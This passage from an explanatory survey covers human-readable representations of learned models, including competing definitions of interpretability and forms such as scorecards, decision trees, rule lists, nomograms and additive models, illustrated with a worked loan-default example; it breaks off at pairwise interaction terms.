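# Human-Readable Representations of Learned Models

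## What does it mean for a person to be able to read a learned model?

A learned model is a function that turns inputs into predictions and learns its parameters from data. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and courts use them to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend. These models are stored as numbers that few people can read. A human-readable representation puts the same content into a form that people without training in machine learning can inspect, such as a table of points, a list of rules, a tree, a set of curves or a paragraph of prose. Research on this subject is called interpretable machine learning or explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Researchers have developed many methods but have not agreed on what "interpretable" means.

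### What training leaves behind

A trained model consists of parameters, which are the fitted numbers, and a structure, which is how the function combines them. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, but parameters can be hard to read even in a model with three inputs.

Suppose a lender wants to predict default from an applicant's debts as a share of yearly income (d), the number of late payments in the past two years (l) and the age in years of the applicant's oldest account (a). The structure is a weighted sum, and training has produced four numbers:

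s = −2.0 + 3.0·d + 0.6·l − 0.1·a

A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a probability. An applicant who owes half a year's income, has paid late twice and has held an account for ten years gets a score of −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of default.

Even if the lender printed all of this on a leaflet, readers would still misinterpret the weights. Debt has the largest weight, but if the lender recorded debt as a percentage instead of a fraction, its weight would shrink to 0.03, the smallest of the three, and every prediction would stay the same. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to importance. The 0.6 for a late payment also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in percentage points. One more late payment takes our applicant from 43% to 57%, but it takes someone with no debts, a clean record and an equally old account from just under 5% to about 8%.

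The weights also depend on which other inputs the model contains. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a linear model of flu risk whose weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. It is therefore a mistake to read that weight as a fact about vaccines.

The lender's model resembles those used in practice. Lipton reports that FICO trains its credit-scoring models by logistic regression, the technique used above, and cites interpretability as a reason. Publishing a larger model helps even less. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that any program on a deterministic computer could "explain" itself by dumping its memory at every instruction, and a neural network could do so by printing all its weights and intermediate values.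 Nobody could use that output except on trivial problems.

### Model, representation and surrogate

Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, propose separating a model's structure from its representation. They describe models as more or less transparent and representations as more or less interpretable. One model can have several representations. The lender could publish the equation, a table of points, or a screen with three sliders and a live percentage, all for the same function. Krause and colleagues add that no technique has a fixed level of interpretability. Classification rules, for example, are considered readable, but a model may contain thousands of them.

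A representation can reveal a lot about a model without showing its internals. Prospector, a tool built by Krause and colleagues, sets one input to the same value in every record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for a range of values and plots the averages as a curve. In one disease-risk model, the curve for blood glucose dipped at the average value because the data preparation had filled in missing results with the average. Many patients who appeared to have average glucose therefore had no recorded result. A curve of averages can also hide the fact that an input raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others. Krause and colleagues conclude that people may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

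Such a curve at least comes from the model itself, whereas a surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the first and is shown to the reader instead. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original's outputs. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them, and the end user may be unable to tell whether they are seeing that one. Correlated inputs make this worse. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) note in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that several explanations can then fit a model's behaviour around one case equally well. They imagine a cancer detector that relies on an artefact in the scan while the explanation highlights plausible tissue, so the clinician trusts the prediction for the wrong reason.

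That explanation has high plausibility (it agrees with what the reader already believes) but low fidelity. Lipton worries that an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience may mislead it. Admissions officers, for example, have justified decisions by citing "leadership" or "originality", which often disguised discrimination.

An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast the key features that govern galaxy formation with the reasons a particular loan application failed. The lender's equation serves both purposes. Our applicant's −0.3 is the starting value of −2.0, plus 1.5 for debt, plus 1.2 for late payments, minus 1.0 for the age of the account, and the same weights apply to everyone else. With more flexible models, one explanation no longer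 serves both purposes. For a single prediction, a saliency map marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, and Lipton warns that changing one pixel can yield a very different map.

### The readers and their questions

Here, a non-expert is someone who lacks training in machine learning but may know far more than the model's developers about the field where the model is used.

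A clinician at the bedside has little time and wants to know whether the prediction is based on anything relevant to the patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such a reader to think in "cognitive chunks", categories that come with expertise, as when a doctor groups autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. They also suspect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

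A loan officer needs to know when to overrule a model's score, and the model's average accuracy is not enough to decide this. In his discussion of trust, Lipton argues that it matters which cases the model gets right, because a model that fails where people judge well will always need supervision.

The applicant sees one decision and wants to know what would change it or how to contest it. Lipton infers that for a decision to be contestable, its explanation must give clear reasoning from claims that could be shown false, and there must be a way to revise the decision if they are.

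An auditor looks for general patterns, such as worse treatment of one group, and can spend days on the search. Sheh and Monteath insist that explanations for compliance and forensic work give the true basis of the decision. For a person puzzled by a service robot, they think a merely plausible explanation may be enough, or even better.

No single representation is likely to suit all four readers. A short list of reasons may be enough for the applicant but nearly useless to the auditor. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of some 400 contributions, therefore defines a model as explainable only with respect to "a certain audience".

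### Competing definitions

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, which rules out anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model can be proved to converge on a unique solution, but this cannot be proved for deep networks.

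Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. He also notes that simulatability can mean being able to read the whole model or being able to run it once. These tasks are very different for a decision tree, which sends each case down a series of branches according to its features. The tree can be enormous while the path for any one case stays short.

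*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the three senses, and keeps its trees simulatable by limiting their depth. But the meaning of the third sense, algorithmic transparency, has changed. Lipton applied the term to training, while *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure by which a model generates an output, and counts as transparent any method that gives a case the same class as the most similar case on record. Two authors who both call a model algorithmically transparent may therefore be making unrelated claims.

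The scheme also includes no method of measurement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that there is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey scored multiple-choice answers about a formula's output, whereas earlier work measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's true output. For decomposability, participants answered questions about how a formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval.

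Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly, as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and spend most of their paper on how to test for it. The most demanding test has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the explanation in hand, and compares how much the explanation helps with how much a human-written one does. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one. The least demanding test involves no people and counts some feature of the model, such as its number of terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this appropriate mainly where earlier experiments with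 people have shown that the count tracks understanding. In their view, much of the literature had skipped such experiments and relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

Three proposals from 2026 try to replace such intuitions with formal conditions. Lobet and Chiaromonte call a model readable if one can write it as

ŷ = g(π(x), z)

where ŷ is the prediction, z is a set of fully interpretable features, π(x) is a set of scores that the model itself computes from the input x, and g is a simple way to combine scores and features. The lender's model fits, with fixed weights for π and a sum for g. The definition also admits models in which a neural network computes a fresh set of weights for every case. The reader then gets an honest sum for each applicant and no account of where the weights came from. Lobet and Chiaromonte are candid that readability does not guarantee sense. One of their image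 classifiers met the condition and predicted accurately, yet its scores picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance.

The second proposal makes prediction by the reader the starting point. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call their first condition inference equivariance. One can run the model and translate its output into the reader's terms, or translate the input first and let the reader predict. The condition holds if both routes always end in the same place:

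τ_Y(f(x)) = f_h(τ_X(x)) for every input x

Here f is the model, f_h is the reader's mental model of it, and τ_X and τ_Y translate inputs and outputs into the reader's words. For our applicant, τ_X gives "owes half a year's income, two late payments, ten-year-old account", and τ_Y might turn 43% into "borderline". The equation holds for this applicant if the reader, given only that description, also arrives at "borderline".

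Barbiero and colleagues regard this condition as necessary but not sufficient. Nobody can check it for every possible input, because even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100 possible values, around 10^30. Correct predictions also do not prove that the reader understands how the model works inside. They also require the model to discard irrelevant input, use concepts with the same meaning as the reader's, and belong to a class of functions that the reader can reason about.

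The third proposal, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping team. It starts by assuming a reader with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies to a thing, and limited time. Three premises follow. The first is that model and reader must agree on what each concept means, at least enough that enlarging an apple raises the model's score for "size" whenever it raises the reader's. The second is that the concepts alone must determine the output, so that changing the background of the picture makes no difference to the verdict "apple". The third is that the model may combine concepts only in ways the reader can handle. For a reader who reasons linearly, this third premise becomes an equation in which the output at any value c must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side: f(c) = ½[f(c+δ)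 + f(c−δ)]. Linear functions satisfy this equation, but for c² the two sides differ by δ².

This is more precise than "reasonable time", but someone still has to find out which combinations a loan applicant can handle, because the equations don't specify them.

### Two hard cases

The Standard Interpretable Model paper mentions a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and". Suppose the lender approves a loan only if all thousand hold. Each condition is plain ("no late payment in March"), so the rule is decomposable. It also fits the form ŷ = g(π(x), z) if a conjunction of a thousand terms counts as simple, though Lobet and Chiaromonte admit that a large number of features can get in the reader's way. It satisfies the first two premises of the Standard Interpretable Model but fails the third, because no person can meaningfully process it. On Lipton's definition, whether the rule is readable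 depends on how much time the reader has. At two seconds a condition, a clerk could run the rule in a little over half an hour, but could not hold it in mind as a whole. Lipton concludes more generally that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list.

What it means to be able to read a model also depends on who is reading it. An applicant who was refused needs only one failed condition to fully explain the refusal, but needs every failed condition to learn how to get approved. An auditor needs all thousand conditions in the model.

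Sheh and Monteath give an example of the opposite case, a model that is hard to understand as a whole even though each step is easy. Let x be a person's monthly spending and y their monthly income, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose people repay when y exceeds x. The true boundary is then the diagonal y = x. An ordinary decision tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it can make only horizontal and vertical cuts and has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If the tree divides the x-axis into n equal strips and sets one cut-off for y in each, it misclassifies a share of 1/(4n) of evenly spread cases. Reducing the error to 1% therefore requires 25 strips and 50 end points, and reducing it to 0.1% requires 500 end points.

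Sheh and Monteath say the resulting rules are as informative to a human as the weights of a neural network. That seems too harsh for a tree of this size. A reader can decide any single case with about six comparisons, so the tree does well on forward simulation, and its questions are all in plain words. But the reader will probably never discover from the rules that the model compares income with spending.

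The case is also a problem for inference equivariance, which must hold for every input. Someone who understands the idea and predicts "repays if income exceeds spending" fails the condition because they disagree with the tree on 1% of cases, all close to the diagonal, while someone who works through the comparisons without understanding anything passes. Barbiero and colleagues could answer that correct prediction was only one of their conditions, but a strict test of prediction can still favor the person who understands less.

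The lender can fix this in two ways. One is to retrain the model with a new input, income minus spending, so that a single question replaces the whole tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this approach when they suggest that an explanation might first define a new unit and then use it. The lender can also leave the tree alone and draw its regions on a chart, where anyone will see a jagged diagonal. Drawing the chart changes only the representation, which supports the distinction that Krause and colleagues drew. It works because there are only two inputs, and a model with twenty could not be charted this way.

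### Form or reader?

Most of these definitions mention a person somewhere. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, would rather leave the person's knowledge out. For them interpretability is "primarily a feature of the *form* of the model", independent of data and of subject knowledge. Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or equals one. The link between a model and what a science already knows is a separate property, which they call explainability and which presupposes some degree of interpretability. (The vocabulary is unsettled here as well. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "interpretability" for a passive characteristic of the model and "explainability" for anything a model does to clarify its workings.)

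There is good reason to separate a model's readability from its agreement with what the reader knows. If the lender's weight for late payments changed from 0.6 to −0.6, the model would absurdly reward people for paying late. It would be just as easy to read, which is why a reader could spot the absurdity. Defining "interpretable" as "agrees with what I know" would hide the errors that reading should expose.

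The argument that interpretability depends on the reader rests on examples in which one person can interpret a model and another cannot. Barbiero and colleagues, in the paper on symmetries, take a model whose output is likely to be "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it. With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0, the scores for (1,0) and (0,1) in any weighted sum add up to the same total as those for (0,0) and (1,1), so the first two cannot both be high while the other two are both low. A researcher who can also use a kinked line, one that changes slope at a certain point, reproduces the model easily, so the same function is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

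Gambhir and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the definition is subjective because the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and that their own ranking of model types is not definitive. They also hold that nobody can interpret a model they cannot access, however simple its mechanism, and access does not depend on form. The remaining disagreement is narrower than it first appears. A model's form determines how many parts it has and how they combine, but whether someone knows the parts and can follow the combination depends on that person. Physicists can often ignore differences between readers because their readers share years of training in the same mathematics. A lender cannot assume that applicants, loan officers and auditors have a similar shared background.

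Barbiero and colleagues think that a general theory can account for the variation among readers. They attribute to Murphy the view that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, and they reply that their own conditions are universal and include the reader as a variable. That is a fair reply, but applying the conditions requires specifying the reader, and for non-experts that information has to come from experiments. Simpler measures of form need the same kind of evidence. For example, a cap on the depth of a decision tree is a sensible stand-in for a reader's limits once someone has observed readers of that kind working with trees of that depth.

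## What forms can a readable model take, and how is each one read?

Developers can write a learned model as a scorecard, a rule, a tree, a table, a chart, a set of curves or an equation. Several of these forms can represent a small model completely, and they differ only in what a reader can see quickly. Larger models need forms that can represent more, but every form becomes unreadable if the model is large enough.

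Suppose the lender wants a model that a clerk can apply without a calculator. An applicant gets 2 points for a late payment in the past two years, 1 point for owing more than 80% of their credit limit, and 1 point for having spent less than a year in their current job. The clerk flags anyone who scores 2 or more for a closer look.

### One loan model in four forms

A scorecard lists the conditions with their points and gives the threshold.

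| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payment in the past two years | 2 |
| High credit use | 1 |
| Under a year in the current job | 1 |
| Flag at a total of | 2 or more |

A single rule gives the same decisions by flagging any applicant who has a late payment, or who has both high credit use and under a year in the job.

As a decision tree, the model looks like this.

```
Late payment?
├─ yes → flag
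└─ no → High credit use?
        ├─ no → do not flag
        └─ yes → Under a year in the job?
                 ├─ yes → flag
                 └─ no → do not flag
```

A decision table has one row for every combination of answers, so three yes-or-no conditions make eight rows. Here, five of those rows end in a flag.

| Row | Late payment | High credit use | Under a year in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
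| 1 | no | no | no | do not flag |
| 2 | no | no | yes | do not flag |
| 3 | no | yes | no | do not flag |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | flag |
| 5 | yes | no | no | flag |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | flag |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | flag |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | flag |

Suppose an applicant has never paid late, uses 90% of her credit limit and started her job eight months ago. On the scorecard she gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points, just enough for a flag. Under the rule, she doesn't meet the condition about late payments, but she does meet the one after "or". In the tree, the clerk answers no, yes and yes and reaches "flag". In the table, she is in row 4.

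The scorecard makes it easy to see how close a case is to the threshold. Our applicant is exactly at it, so losing any one point would clear her, while someone with 4 points is far above it. Readers can also see that a late payment is enough by itself to reach the threshold. But the decisions don't show that a late payment is exactly twice as serious as high credit use, because every applicant would get the same decision if the lender gave 5 points for a late payment instead of 2.

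The rule is better for working out what to change. Our applicant can lower her credit use or apply again in four months, and either would be enough. To find what guarantees a clear result, a reader has to negate the rule, and it is easy to make a mistake when swapping "and" with "or". An applicant is sure to get a clear result if she has no late payment and either normal credit use or at least a year in the job.

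The tree is the quickest to use because the clerk can stop after one question for anyone with a late payment. But the order of the questions is partly a choice. A tree that starts with credit use can produce the same eight decisions, though it needs four questions instead of three because the late payment question then appears in both branches. The fact that a question comes first is therefore only weak evidence that it matters most.

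The table suits an auditor, who can check that it covers every combination and look for rows that seem wrong. Reading it requires no arithmetic or logic. The one risk is taking "five rows out of eight" to mean "five applicants out of eight", which could be wrong because late payments may be rare. Experiments are needed to find out whether these differences affect people's decisions.

The forms also stop being readable at different sizes. A table doubles in size with every yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions need 1,024 rows. Inputs such as age or blood pressure must first be divided into bands. *Petal-X* (2024) describes this for the chart of SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk. The chart's makers merged two cholesterol measurements to leave four predictors, then divided age into steps of five years and blood pressure into steps of 20 mmHg. Each cell shows the risk for a person in the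 middle of every band. A trivial change can therefore move a patient near the edge of a band to another cell, while another patient's blood pressure can fall by 15 mmHg without changing the risk shown.

A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 end points, so people struggle to understand the whole tree even though the path for each case is short. Trees grow this large partly because ordinary training chooses the question that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier choices. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared such trees with trees from GOSDT, a method that searches for the best small tree overall. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and predicted almost as well, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

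### Rule lists

Multiple rules can form a rule set, which the reader can take in any order, or a rule list, which the reader follows from the top, stopping at the first rule that applies. Written as a rule list, the loan model is: if there is a late payment, flag; otherwise, if there is high credit use and under a year in the job, flag; otherwise, do not flag.

The order makes no difference here because both rules lead to a flag. It would matter if the lender added the rule "if the oldest account is more than ten years old, do not flag" at the top. The rule about late payments would then apply only to people with younger accounts, even though its wording had not changed, and anyone who quoted it alone would get some cases wrong. Long lists become hard to read because each rule applies only when none of the rules above it does, so a reader of the twentieth rule must also check the first nineteen.

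Rule lists are compact. Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and vice versa, but *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that lists can express more than trees of the same size.

Training can produce a short list directly. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that looks for the list with the lowest value of

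R = error + λK

where the error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is the price of each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth including.

CORELS builds candidate lists from a set of predefined conditions. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so CORELS can reject many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 32% of cases, which gives R = 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of cases, its R can't be lower than 0.36, whatever rules follow. CORELS can then discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once CORELS has checked or discarded every list, the best one it found is provably the best that those conditions allow on the training data. Angelino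 and colleagues report that CORELS usually found this list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to prove it was the best.

One of their lists predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three priors, predict yes.
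4. Otherwise, predict no.

The rule list predicts that a 23-year-old with three priors will reoffend, but that a 24-year-old with the same record will not. That jump may be hard to defend, but anyone reading the list can find it in a few seconds. Angelino and colleagues found their lists about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending whose workings are secret. They also warn against basing policy on the lists, because the lists make predictions without describing causes.

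The penalty per rule, λ, also excludes rules that apply to very few cases, and readers can't see this in the finished list. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a share λ of the training cases. If only 0.8% of the lender's past applicants had no late payment but high credit use and a new job, CORELS with λ = 0.01 would drop the second rule. Our applicant would no longer be flagged, even if the rule had been right about everyone in her position. The same λ limits the list's length, since predicting the more common outcome for everyone is wrong in at most half of the cases. With λ = 0.01, no optimal list can have more than 50 rules. That is still far more than anyone can keep in mind. Lists are short in practice because a few rules capture most of what the conditions can predict.

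### Weights and odds

Rules and flags leave out how likely the outcome is. The lender's earlier equation,

s = −2.0 + 3.0·d + 0.6·l − 0.1·a,

does give a probability, but one more late payment took one applicant from 43% to 57% and another from just under 5% to about 8%. Odds make the two changes comparable. *An early warning tool for predicting mortality risk of COVID-19 patients* (2020) defines them as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In logistic regression, the score s is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies the odds:

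new odds = old odds × e^(change in s)

One more late payment multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8, for every applicant. The first applicant's odds rise from 0.74 to 1.35 and the second's from 0.05 to 0.09. One more year of account history multiplies the odds by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9.

"1.8 times the odds" means roughly "1.8 times the risk" only when the risk is small. The second applicant's risk grows by a factor of 1.75, but the first applicant's risk, which starts higher, grows by a factor of only 1.35.

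Individual weights stop being readable when inputs move together. Suppose the lender also records reminder letters and has sent exactly one for every late payment. Weights of 0.6 for late payments and 0 for letters give the same predictions as 0.3 and 0.3, or as 1.6 and −1.0. In the last version, reminder letters seem to lower a borrower's risk. Which version is right can't be determined from the data, so only the sum of the two weights has a clear meaning.

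A linear model is also hard to read when it has too many terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counted the terms with non-zero weights across its 137 datasets with numerical outcomes. LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, kept fewer terms than ordinary linear regression and did not differ significantly from it in predictive performance. Adding squares and products of the inputs improved the predictions but sharply increased the number of terms.

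### Scorecards that show a risk

A scorecard can give a probability if it comes with a table that converts the total score into one. Doctors use a scorecard called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives 1 point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke.

| Total points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
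| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has 3 points and a risk of 5.9%. The reader can also see that each additional point multiplies the risk by nearly 1.5.

A panel of experts chose the CHADS₂ points. Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its weights, which can make the risks inaccurate. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead train the whole numbers directly, with a method called RiskSLIM. It minimises

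(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ · (number of conditions with non-zero points)

where n is the number of training cases, sᵢ is the score of case i, and yᵢ is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it didn't. The points must be whole numbers from a small range such as −5 to 5.

The first part, the logistic loss, measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. If the model predicts a 90% risk of default, the case adds about 0.1 if the borrower defaults and 2.3 if the borrower repays. The second part is a penalty of C₀ for each condition on the card. With C₀ = 0.01, a condition is included only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. A developer can also set C₀ close to zero and fix the maximum number of conditions, or add other requirements, such as a limit of three age thresholds per card.

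Such training could have produced the lender's 2, 1 and 1 points. If the starting value were −2, the totals would convert as follows.

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The card gives more information than the rule, which treats a 50% risk and an 88% risk alike. It is also easier to adjust. To flag only the riskiest applicants, the lender can raise the card's threshold to 3 and leave the rest unchanged, but would have to rewrite the rule as "late payment, and either high credit use or under a year in the job". Ustun and Rudin list the ability to choose a threshold after deployment as one advantage of risk scores.

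Finding the best card is hard because 20 conditions with 11 possible values each allow more than 10²⁰ cards. RiskSLIM approximates the loss with straight lines, which are quick to compute, and discards whole groups of cards that can't beat the best one so far. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, a standard algorithm of this type got stuck and had found only a poor card after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's version had a good card after nine minutes and the best one after almost four hours. Proof that a card is the best possible is useful even if the card is bad, because the developer then knows that the requirements were too strict and that a longer search wouldn't help.

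In RiskSLIM's formula, one point always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so it can't produce a table like that of CHADS₂, where a point multiplies the odds by about 1.5. *FasterRisk* (2022), a successor designed to run within minutes on a small computer, adds a multiplier that rescales the points before they are converted to a risk, while the card still shows whole numbers. FasterRisk also produces a large collection of cards with nearly the same accuracy, so a developer can choose the most sensible one. With so many comparable cards, readers should be cautious about any single one. If two conditions overlap heavily, a card built with a penalty for each condition will probably include only one of them, but the omitted condition may still be relevant.

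Scorecards become hard to read when they have many lines or when one input appears on several lines. Suppose a card gives 1 point for credit use above 60% and another for credit use above 80%. Someone at 85% gets both, but a hurried reader may count only the second.

### Nomograms

A nomogram is a chart for adding up the contributions of a model's inputs without cutting those inputs into bands. *A Nomogram for Predicting ADHD and ASD* explains how to use one. The top line is a scale of points, and below it is one line for each input. The reader finds the person's value on an input's line, goes straight up to the points scale and notes the number. After doing this for every input, the reader adds the numbers, finds the total on a second scale near the bottom and goes straight down to read the probability.

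The points come from the fitted weights. In a formula given by *Building a Nomogram for Metabolic Syndrome Using Logistic Regression*, the input with the widest range of contributions gets a line from 0 to 100, and the others are scaled to match:

points = 100 × (contribution − smallest contribution of that input) / widest range

If debt in the lender's equation ranges from 0 to 1 year's income, late payments from 0 to 4 and account age from 0 to 20 years, their contributions span 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Debt has the widest span, so its line runs from 0 to 100 points. On the same scale, each late payment is worth 20 points. The account-age line runs backwards, from 67 points for a new account to 0 for a 20-year-old one. The applicant from the earlier calculation, who owes half a year's income, has paid late twice and has a ten-year-old account, gets 50 + 40 + 33 = 123 points. This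 total corresponds to a probability of 43% on the bottom scale, as before.

Unlike the size of a weight, the length of a line doesn't depend on the input's units, but it does depend on the range printed on the chart. If the account-age line went up to 40 years, it would be the longest on the chart, although hardly any applicant has an account that old. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (2024) argues that the nomogram was designed for computation and is hard to interpret. It proposes a plot that shows how each input's contributions are distributed among the people in a dataset, so that rare extremes no longer look important.

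Recent nomograms can also show nonlinear effects. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) covers models, fitted on 32,543 patients, that predict the risk of dying within a year of a heart transplant. Each row of its nomograms plots a predictor's points against its value, with negative points for values that lower the risk. The points have no confidence intervals, so a clinician can't tell from the chart how certain each one is.

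Nomograms fail when inputs interact. If the effect of one input depends on another, a single line can't give the right number of points for everyone. *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (2023) says that showing interactions would make nomograms less accessible and interpretable, and describes translating models with interactions for clinicians as unfinished work.

### Curves

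A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where E[y] is the expected outcome (here, the probability of default), β₀ is the starting value, and each f is a function of one input that can take any shape. For a yes-or-no outcome, g turns the probability into log-odds, so the right-hand side is a score like the lender's s. Weighted sums are the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

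Suppose the lender trains such a model and gets this curve for the age of the oldest account:

| Age of oldest account | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | +0.9 |
| 1 to 3 years | +0.5 |
| 3 to 8 years | 0.0 |
| Over 8 years | −0.4 |

Its plot is a staircase that descends from left to right. A reader might describe it as follows: "The risk is highest for people whose oldest account is less than a year old. It falls over the next few years, and after eight years a longer history makes no further difference. All else equal, the odds of default are about 3.7 times as high in the first year as after the eighth." The 3.7 is e^1.3, because the two steps are 1.3 apart. With the lender's straight line, which has a slope of −0.1 a year, the twenty-first year helps as much as the first.

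A contribution of zero leaves the score unchanged, but it doesn't mean there is no risk. The edges of the steps also need careful reading. The drop when an account turns three is there because the software sorted the data into bins, not because anything happens to the borrower that day.

That sorting is the first step in training an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of GAM that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a free software package. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the procedure:

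1. Sort the values of each input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases, and set every curve to zero.
2. Take the first input alone and grow a very small tree that predicts the remaining errors from it.
3. Multiply the tree's predictions by a small number, the learning rate, and add them to that input's curve.
4. Recalculate the errors and move on to the next input.
5. After the last input, return to the first, and repeat the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

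In a simplified example, default is coded as 1 and repayment as 0, and the model starts from an average of 0.20. People with a late payment default half of the time, so their average error is 0.30. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises their part of the curve by only 0.003, so the next input starts with almost the same errors. After 300 cycles, that part of the curve reaches about 0.285 if no other input accounts for any of the difference.

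Each tree uses only one input, so the model can't include interactions between inputs and reduces to one lookup table per input. To make a prediction, the model looks up one number for each input, adds the numbers and converts the sum. The plots therefore show the whole model, not an approximation of it.

The small steps matter most when inputs are correlated. *InterpretML* says that they keep the order of the inputs from affecting the result, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) says that they reduce the effects of correlation. Both claims hold up to a point in the example with reminder letters. With a learning rate of 1, the curve for late payments would get the whole 0.30 in the first step, and the curve for letters would get nothing. With a rate of 0.01, each curve ends up at about 0.15. This split is more even and doesn't depend on the order, but both curves look half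 as steep as the pattern they share, so someone who sees only one of them will underestimate how different people with late payments are. A GAM therefore becomes hard to read when its inputs are correlated, even if each curve is clear.

People can also have too many curves to look at. One hospital dataset in the 2021 paper had 46 inputs, which means 46 plots.

Keeping the inputs separate didn't reduce accuracy much in the first tests. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues compared the models on five datasets by the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. On income data, that chance was 0.928 for both the EBM and LightGBM, a leading method that combines many trees, and 0.907 for logistic regression. The developers ran these tests themselves, using default settings. Nori and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that LightGBM did better than EBMs in more than half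 of their experiments without privacy protection.

### Pairs of inputs

A sum of separate curves can't represent some patterns. Suppose high credit use raises the risk of default only for people in a new job. The risk is 27% for people with both conditions and just under 5% for everyone else, or −1 and −3 in log-odds. No pair of curves fits these values, for the same reason that the student's weighted sums couldn't match "exactly one of two inputs". The log-odds for "neither" and "both" add up to −4 and those for the other two groups add up to −6, but a sum of curves would make the two totals equal.

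Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore add a small number of terms that depend on two inputs at once:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

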